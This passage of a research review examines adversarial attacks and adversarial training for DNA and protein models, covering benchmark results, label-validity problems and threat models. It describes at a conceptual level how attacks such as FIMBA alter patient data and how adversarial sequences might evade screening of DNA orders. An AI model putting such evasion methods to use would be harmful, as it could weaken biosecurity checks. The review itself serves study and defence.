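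Luo and colleagues also built GenoAdv, a dataset of adversarial DNA sequences generated with three attacks, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and FIMBA, the last of which was designed for genomic data. They report that training on GenoAdv improved results by 34.71% compared with training on TextFooler examples alone. But in their table, averaged over all models and attacks, models kept 38.4% of their accuracy with GenoAdv and 38.0% with TextFooler examples. Large percentage gains occur mainly under BERT-Attack, where scores start near zero. HyenaDNA, for example, rose from 0.81% to 5.23%. Even training that included BERT-Attack examples therefore gave almost no protection against a new BERT-Attack.

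The attacks seem to have been too weak in some tests and too destructive in others. PGD's success rate against HyenaDNA averaged 47.9%, but it was above 90% on 12 of the 26 datasets and never exceeded about 25% on the other 14. On one mouse dataset, PGD's success rate was 0%, while BERT-Attack's was 100%. These results suggest that PGD sometimes failed for technical reasons, though the two attacks also change the input in different ways.

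Quantisation raises the same doubt. It stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, not to defend against attacks. When Luo and colleagues quantised DNABERT-2 to 8 bits, TextFooler's success rate fell from 92.4% to 19.9%, a far larger improvement than any of the trained defences gave that model. They suggest that lower precision disturbs the importance scores TextFooler uses to choose where to attack. If so, the model may be nearly as vulnerable as before, with TextFooler targeting the wrong parts of the sequence. Testing the quantised model on sequences that fooled the full-precision model would help settle this.

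The benchmark does not test whether sequences altered by BERT-Attack keep their function, so the attack's near-total success may not mean the models are fragile. Even in text, its substitutions often change the meaning. Luo and colleagues found that attacks often alter biologically important regions, and took this as a sign that the models have learned meaningful features. But if an attack breaks the part of a sequence that makes it a promoter, and the model stops classifying it as one, the model's new prediction is correct. Adversarial training that kept the original label would then train the model on a wrong label.

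Random mutations carry a similar risk. *Nucleic Transformer* describes a DNA model trained with them. Its developers concede that some mutations may change the true label, but expect the network to ignore the resulting errors. That is reasonable for random errors, which mostly don't push the model in a consistent direction. An attack selects the changes that most affect the classifier's output, so its mislabelled examples could do much more harm.

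### Repeated attacks on immune-receptor models

Work on proteins provides the fullest report of clean performance. T cells recognise infected cells when their surface receptors bind to fragments called epitopes. Models that predict these pairings could help in designing vaccines, but databases contain very few pairs known not to bind. Developers therefore create non-binding examples by shuffling known binding pairs or adding receptors from healthy people.

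Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative attack-and-defend framework for improving TCR-epitope binding prediction models*, found that five such models confidently predicted binding for sequences that could not be real receptors. One consisted of just two amino acids. Their method repeats a cycle:

1. Use reinforcement learning to train a protein language model to write receptor sequences that the predictor scores highly.
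2. Keep the high-scoring sequences that two other programs judge unlike real receptors, and label them as non-binding.
3. Fine-tune the predictor on these sequences together with ordinary binding and non-binding pairs, then attack it again.

By the third round, the attacks produced very few new errors. This is better evidence of robustness than a test on old examples because the attack starts afresh each round, although it is always the same kind of attack. The sequences also differ from the adversarial examples in other studies because the generator produces them from scratch instead of altering a real input within a set limit.

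The researchers then fine-tuned each original predictor on all 9,694 sequences from the five sets of attacks. They compared the results with a simple filter that rejects sequences of implausible length or with long repeats. The clean accuracies below assume that half of the test pairs bind and that the two kinds of ordinary non-binding pairs make up a quarter each, as in the full dataset:

| Model | Adversarial sequences rejected: original model | With the filter | After fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, before → after fine-tuning |
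|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATM-TCR | 23.2% | 79.3% | 79.6% | 64.4% → 63.6% |
| ERGO-LSTM | 30.9% | 81.6% | 91.7% | 51.7% → 60.7% |
| PiTE | 17.6% | 78.6% | 99.1% | 89.1% → 88.9% |
| catELMo MLP | 11.7% | 85.5% | 99.0% | 86.5% → 91.0% |
| netTCR-2.0 | 10.1% | 79.8% | 97.0% | 59.7% → 60.2% |

The filter, which needs no training, could provide most of the improvement on adversarial sequences. Fine-tuning still caught many sequences that the filter missed, except for ATM-TCR, where it added almost nothing.

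Changes in clean accuracy ranged from −0.8 to +9.0 points, so this training caused no large loss. ERGO-LSTM, which gained the most, had started barely above chance. The gains may not come from the adversarial sequences, because fine-tuning also used ordinary pairs from a reserved pool that the original models had never seen. A version fine-tuned on those pairs alone would show how much the adversarial sequences contributed.

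No laboratory tested whether the generated receptors bind. A sequence of two amino acids can safely be labeled non-binding, but the sequences from later rounds looked more and more like real receptors. These later sequences are the most useful for training if their labels are correct, but they are also the most likely to be mislabeled.

### Smaller changes in newer studies

Recent studies have paid more attention to realistic changes. *(Be Cautious!) Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations* tested 11 large biological models and found that many performed much worse after seemingly minor changes, so high clean accuracy did not guarantee reliability. *SafeGenes* (2025) tests models that predict the effects of mutations, using FGSM and an attack on the embeddings. As with text, the shifted embeddings need not match any real sequence.

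*Enhancing Genomic Foundation Model Robustness through Iterative Black-Box Adversarial Training* (2025) attacked a classifier built on DNABERT-2 and allowed much smaller changes than Yoo and colleagues did, two or three letters in 300. The search also had to keep the GC content balanced and preserve known functional patterns. These limits make an altered promoter more likely to still be a promoter, but they don't guarantee it.

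*Adversarial Genomic Sequences Could Evade Biosecurity Screening* reports that, under similar limits, ten rounds of adversarial training lowered the attack success rate on promoter classification from about 40–45% to 20–30%.

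## Why genomics adopted adversarial training later

How late genomics was depends on what one counts:

| | Images | Text | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of a neural network | 2013 | 2016 | 2019 |
| Shared attack tools | AutoAttack, 2020 (other libraries came earlier) | TextAttack, 2020 | GenoArmory, 2025 |
| Shared robustness benchmark | RobustBench, 2020 | By 2023 | GenoArmory, 2025 |

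Koo and colleagues presented their work on adversarial training with synthetic DNA at a machine-learning workshop in June 2019, though someone may have tried the method on DNA earlier. The method had been used on text about three years before that, and on images three years before text, so its first use on DNA was not strikingly late. But Koo and colleagues wanted clearer explanations rather than protection from attackers. Kuleshov and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained DNA classifier in 2021. In 2023, Sadria and colleagues wrote that researchers had still mainly applied the method to images and text.

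Genomics clearly got a shared benchmark later than image and language research. Luo and colleagues describe GenoArmory as the first unified benchmark of attacks on genomic models and cite counterparts for images and text from 2020 to 2023. They also found no defence designed specifically for genomic models, so they borrowed all of theirs from other fields.

Until then, genomics had no common robustness test, so each group chose its own attack and budget, and their results are hard to compare. In *FIMBA*, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024) called their study one of the first on the robustness of genomic models. Luo and colleagues described FIMBA as the only earlier attack in genomics, although their introduction mentions codon attacks on DNABERT-2.

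Genomics adopted adversarial training later partly because DNA language models came later. TextFooler appeared within about a year of BERT, the text model it attacked. DNABERT came out in 2021 and DNABERT-2 in 2023, and Yoo and colleagues attacked DNABERT-2 in 2024. This can't fully explain the delay, because biologists had been training convolutional networks on DNA since the mid-2010s.

The researchers describe several other obstacles but did not measure how much any of them slowed the field, so the explanations below are mostly inference.

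### A small change can alter the right answer

Adversarial training keeps the original label for every altered input, which is usually safe for photographs when ε is small. In DNA, two changes of the same size can have completely different effects, so the original label may no longer be correct.

An adversarial attack limited to changing one letter of DNA can either preserve a protein or alter it. Changing the codon GCT to GCC leaves the protein the same because both codons specify the amino acid alanine. In the gene for beta-globin, part of the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, changing GAG to GTG replaces glutamic acid with valine. This produces the sickle-cell variant, which causes sickle-cell disease in people who inherit it from both parents.

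Most single-letter changes to the protein-coding part of a gene alter the protein. A 300-letter stretch has 900 possible single-letter changes. If all 61 codons that specify amino acids are equally common, about 220 of these changes leave the protein unchanged, around 640 replace an amino acid, and around 40 create a stop signal that cuts the protein short. Many of the replacements do little harm, but they can't be identified from the distance between sequences.

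An attack can use only the 220 synonymous changes, as Kuleshov and colleagues' attack did, so that the protein sequence stays the same. Even these changes are not always harmless, since they can affect how the cell processes the gene's RNA. Promoters and other control regions have no similar table of safe substitutions.

In *EvoAug*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2023) list only two kinds of safe change for control regions in DNA: small shifts along the genome and the reverse complement, which is the same stretch read from the opposite strand (GATTC becomes GAATC). Photographs allow more, since a picture of a cat still shows a cat after it is shifted, enlarged or rotated. Neither of the DNA changes is much use to an attacker looking for a worst case.

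Other researchers assume that small changes are harmless and add conditions to make this more likely. Krishnan and Rangarajan attacked promoter classifiers with two or three substitutions, preferring swaps between A and G or between C and T because these are common in evolution. They still call it "an assumption, not a proof" that the label stays the same.

### Models built to notice single mutations

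Some genomic models are useful only if they respond to small changes. Variant-effect models estimate whether a mutation is harmful, and the mutation often changes only a single letter of DNA or a single amino acid.

In *SafeGenes*, Huixin Zhan and Jason Moore tested models of this kind. Each model is a protein language model, which assigns a probability to every amino acid in a sequence. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities for the normal protein and for the mutated one, and takes the absolute difference λ. The estimated probability that the mutation is harmful is then

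$$\hat{p} = \frac{2}{1+e^{-\lambda}} - 1$$

The estimate is 91% when λ is 3, 24% when λ is 0.5, and zero when the model treats the two proteins as equally likely. If a developer trained such a model to give almost the same output for any two sequences that differ by one amino acid, λ would be close to zero for every such mutation, and the model would classify them all as harmless.

Lee and colleagues have the best evidence that something like this happens in practice, although they used random changes instead of adversarial ones. They trained networks to predict which stretches of DNA are accessible to other molecules in the cell, then compared the predictions with laboratory measurements of the effects of mutations throughout 15 control regions. Networks trained with random mutations or random noise did poorly. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that such training flattens the network's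 response around each sequence, which reduces the predicted effect of single-letter variants.

Lee and colleagues scored the networks by correlation, which stays the same if all predictions shrink by the same factor. The training must therefore have distorted which mutations looked important relative to others, as well as making every predicted effect smaller.

Lee and colleagues' remedy was to finish training on unaltered sequences. The same networks then predicted the effects of mutations better than normally trained ones did. This remedy might not suit adversarial training, because a final phase on clean data could also undo the robustness. Lee and colleagues did not test their networks against adversarial attacks, so their results don't show whether this happens.

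The objection is much weaker for models that classify whole regions. In most of Lee and colleagues' tests, random changes improved accuracy even before the final phase. The researchers suggest that DNA outside genes tolerates many changes. For networks that predict where particular proteins bind, the final phase made no significant difference. Developers of promoter classifiers therefore have less reason to avoid adversarial training than developers of variant-effect models.

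### Four letters instead of pixel values

Nucleotides are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a small amount, and FGSM and PGD don't apply directly to DNA. This makes adversarial training harder. Testing is easier when the attacker can change only a few nucleotides, because a tester can try every possible change.

A 300-letter sequence has 900 neighbours that differ in one letter. It has 403,650 that differ in two, because there are 44,850 pairs of positions and nine ways to change each pair. A model that classifies 1,000 sequences a second can check every one-letter neighbour in about a second and every two-letter neighbour in about seven minutes. Doing this for each test sequence gives the model's exact robust accuracy on those sequences against changes of one or two letters. Gradient masking can't distort the figure, and no stronger attack can lower it. Image researchers can almost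 never get an exact figure for large networks.

The advantage disappears quickly as the budget grows. With three letter changes allowed, a sequence has 120 million neighbours, which take about 33 hours to check. With 30, the smallest budget that Yoo and colleagues used, it has more than 10⁵⁵.

Repeating exhaustive search during training also takes a lot of compute. With 100,000 training sequences, testing every one-letter neighbour takes 90 million runs of the model per pass over the data, while training with seven-step PGD on embeddings takes 800,000 gradient computations. A gradient computation takes more compute than a plain run, but less than a hundred times more, so PGD takes less compute overall.

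Text, like DNA, is made of discrete symbols, and in 2016 text researchers got around this by perturbing embeddings instead. Genomics researchers could have copied this method at once, and some later did, including Jin and colleagues in their 2022 methylation model. So DNA's four-letter alphabet probably explains little of the delay.

Shifting embeddings is also a poor way to estimate real risk, as Zhan and Moore's results show. They applied FGSM to the embeddings of protein sequences with ε = 0.01 and measured the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen harmful mutation above a randomly chosen harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). For mutations linked to cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.62 in one analysis and from 0.78 to 0.73 in another. For mutations linked to irregular heartbeat, it fell only from 0.80 to 0.78.

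A second attack put ten embeddings in front of each sequence and trained them until harmless mutations looked harmful. It lowered the AUC by up to 10 points, with the largest drops in the smaller models.

The shifted embeddings may not correspond to any protein, just as a small shift in the embedding of "good" doesn't produce the embedding of another word. The ten learned embeddings don't correspond to amino acids either. A patient's mutation could not produce such an input, and someone able to insert numbers into the middle of a hospital's model could presumably change its answer directly. The falls in AUC therefore don't show that any real mutation would mislead the models, but one could still do so, because a real substitution can move an embedding much further than 0.01.

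Zhan and Moore also describe the second attack inconsistently, writing in one place that they updated the model's own weights and in another that they changed only the learned embeddings. If the weights changed too, part of the fall may come from damage to the model.

### Checking labels in a laboratory

Substituting a word can also change the right answer for a text, but people can check by reading it. Checking whether an altered promoter still works requires making the DNA, putting it into cells and measuring the result. Yoo and colleagues used GC content and database searches instead, and they acknowledge that biological experiments would strengthen their findings. Krishnan and Rangarajan also leave laboratory tests to future work.

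The most convincing reason for genomics' slow start on robustness seems to be that attacks are hard to evaluate. An attack on DNA is easy to program, but without checking whether the altered sequences keep their original labels, nobody can tell how many of its successes are real model errors.

Simulated DNA avoids the problem because the researchers write the rule that decides each label. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) includes an attack using simulated DNA, in which a sequence is positive if it contains certain motifs, short patterns such as those that proteins bind to. The researchers joined the pieces of DNA that most strongly activated the network's first-layer pattern detectors, and confirmed that the resulting 500-letter sequences contained no motif. The network still classified them as positive. It also classified sequences with genuine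 motifs as negative when the researchers surrounded the motifs with DNA that activated the detectors as little as possible.

These are certainly errors, but they don't come from small changes to real sequences, and nobody fully knows the rules of real gene control. Koo and colleagues' 2019 study had the same strength and limitation.

Existing laboratory data could provide trustworthy labels for adversarial examples. The experiment that Lee and colleagues used measured the effects of mutations across 15 control regions, so it shows which single changes have almost no effect. An attack limited to those changes would need no new laboratory work. However, it would cover only those 15 regions, and two changes that have almost no effect separately may have a larger effect together.

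### Small datasets

Some genomic datasets are tiny. Duncan, Mitchell and Moses (2024), in *Improving the performance of supervised deep learning for regulatory genomics*, used one with 4,293 yeast sequences, of which only 198 bind the protein being studied. Laboratory work can't always supply more examples, because a genome contains a limited number of binding sites. Robustness can require far more data than ordinary accuracy, so a developer with 198 positive examples might reasonably expect little from adversarial training.

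But this reason doesn't apply to the whole field. Another of Duncan and colleagues' datasets has nearly 1.9 million human training sequences, almost 40 times the number of training photographs in CIFAR-10, which researchers used to develop PGD training. Small datasets can even favour the method, as they did in Koo and colleagues' study.

### Borrowing changes from evolution

Many biologists want more accurate predictions and clearer explanations, and they can get both without adversarial attacks. EvoAug, for example, randomly alters training sequences in ways that imitate evolution. It mutates letters, deletes or inserts short stretches, and swaps the two halves of a sequence around a random break point. While training on these altered sequences, it keeps the original labels, as adversarial training does, even though some changes will destroy the sequence's function.

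*EvoAug-TF* (Yu, Muthukumar and Koo) defends the practice as a prior, a starting assumption that the data can later correct. Inserting letters, for example, assumes that the distance between motifs doesn't matter. Where that is false, the network may unlearn the assumption in the final phase of training, which uses unaltered sequences.

Data augmentation can produce large gains. Yu and colleagues trained networks to predict the activity of enhancers, stretches of DNA that boost gene activity, in fruit-fly cells. A network trained with augmentation on a quarter of the data did better than one trained normally on all of it.

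Duncan and colleagues used changes produced by evolution. In phylogenetic augmentation, the training program replaces a sequence with its counterpart from a related species. The two sequences descend from the same ancestral sequence. For 191,109 fruit-fly sequences, they found 10.6 million counterparts in 136 other species, or about 55 each. Natural selection may have removed changes that break an important sequence, so the old label is more likely to hold than after random mutation. It can still be wrong where the species have diverged, so Duncan and colleagues also finish training on the original sequences.

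| Prediction task | Normal training | Phylogenetic augmentation, then original data |
|---|---|---|
| Fly enhancers, developmental genes (correlation) | 0.661 | 0.689 |
| Fly enhancers, housekeeping genes (correlation) | 0.741 | 0.779 |
| Accessible human DNA (area under the precision–recall curve) | 0.536 | 0.575 |

These methods may explain why adversarial training has spread slowly since 2023, but they came too late to explain the years before. Peter Koo worked on both the 2019 study and EvoAug, so at least one group took up data augmentation without abandoning adversarial training. Koo Lab's research page, *Interpretable Deep Learning for Regulatory Genomics*, lists robust training standards for genomics among the lab's aims.

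Neither form of augmentation looks for the worst case, so neither can replace adversarial training against a determined attacker. To combine the approaches, a program could test the 55 or so counterparts of each fly sequence and train on the one with the highest loss. This would find the worst case among changes that have already occurred in evolution, but an attacker could use other changes.

### Who would attack a genomic model?

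Spammers and malware writers clearly gain from fooling the models that detect them. It is harder to name someone who would gain from making a research model mistake a promoter for ordinary DNA. Without an attacker to defend against, even a small loss of clean accuracy may not be worth accepting.

Security research in genomics concentrated on privacy rather than adversarial attacks. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi cite a 2022 review that names the anonymity of genetic data as the field's biggest concern, and Zhan and Moore make the same point. This priority makes sense because a genome can identify a person and also reveals information about their relatives.

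Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi argue that attacks on the models deserve attention too, since altering a single patient's record could have devastating consequences. Their attack, FIMBA, targets models that detect cancer or COVID-19 from gene activity. It finds the genes that most affect the model's decisions, then looks for a real sample that resembles the patient's and that the model already gets wrong. It moves the patient's values for those genes most of the way towards that sample's values. This is meant to make the result look like an ordinary mistake by the model. The attacker needs no gradients, only similar data, which is often public.

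An attacker could edit a patient's gene-activity file to fool a model, but this threat is not a very persuasive reason for adversarial training. Someone who can edit the file can often do harm more simply, for example by swapping it with another patient's. Protecting the records would stop both attacks.

Attackers have a clearer motive to fool the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences, and Krishnan and Rangarajan name such checks as a possible use for robust classifiers. As with malware, the attacker controls the input and wants a wrong answer. The attacker also needs the altered sequence to keep working, so training on sequences that have lost their function, with their old labels, would prepare a classifier for attacks that nobody has a reason to make.

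Interest in the security of genomic models has grown quickly, and it extends beyond altered inputs. Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, studied attacks that plant corrupted sequences in the public databases used to train DNA models. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) covers attempts to recover training sequences from a model's output. Adversarial training as used on images and text is not designed to stop either attack.
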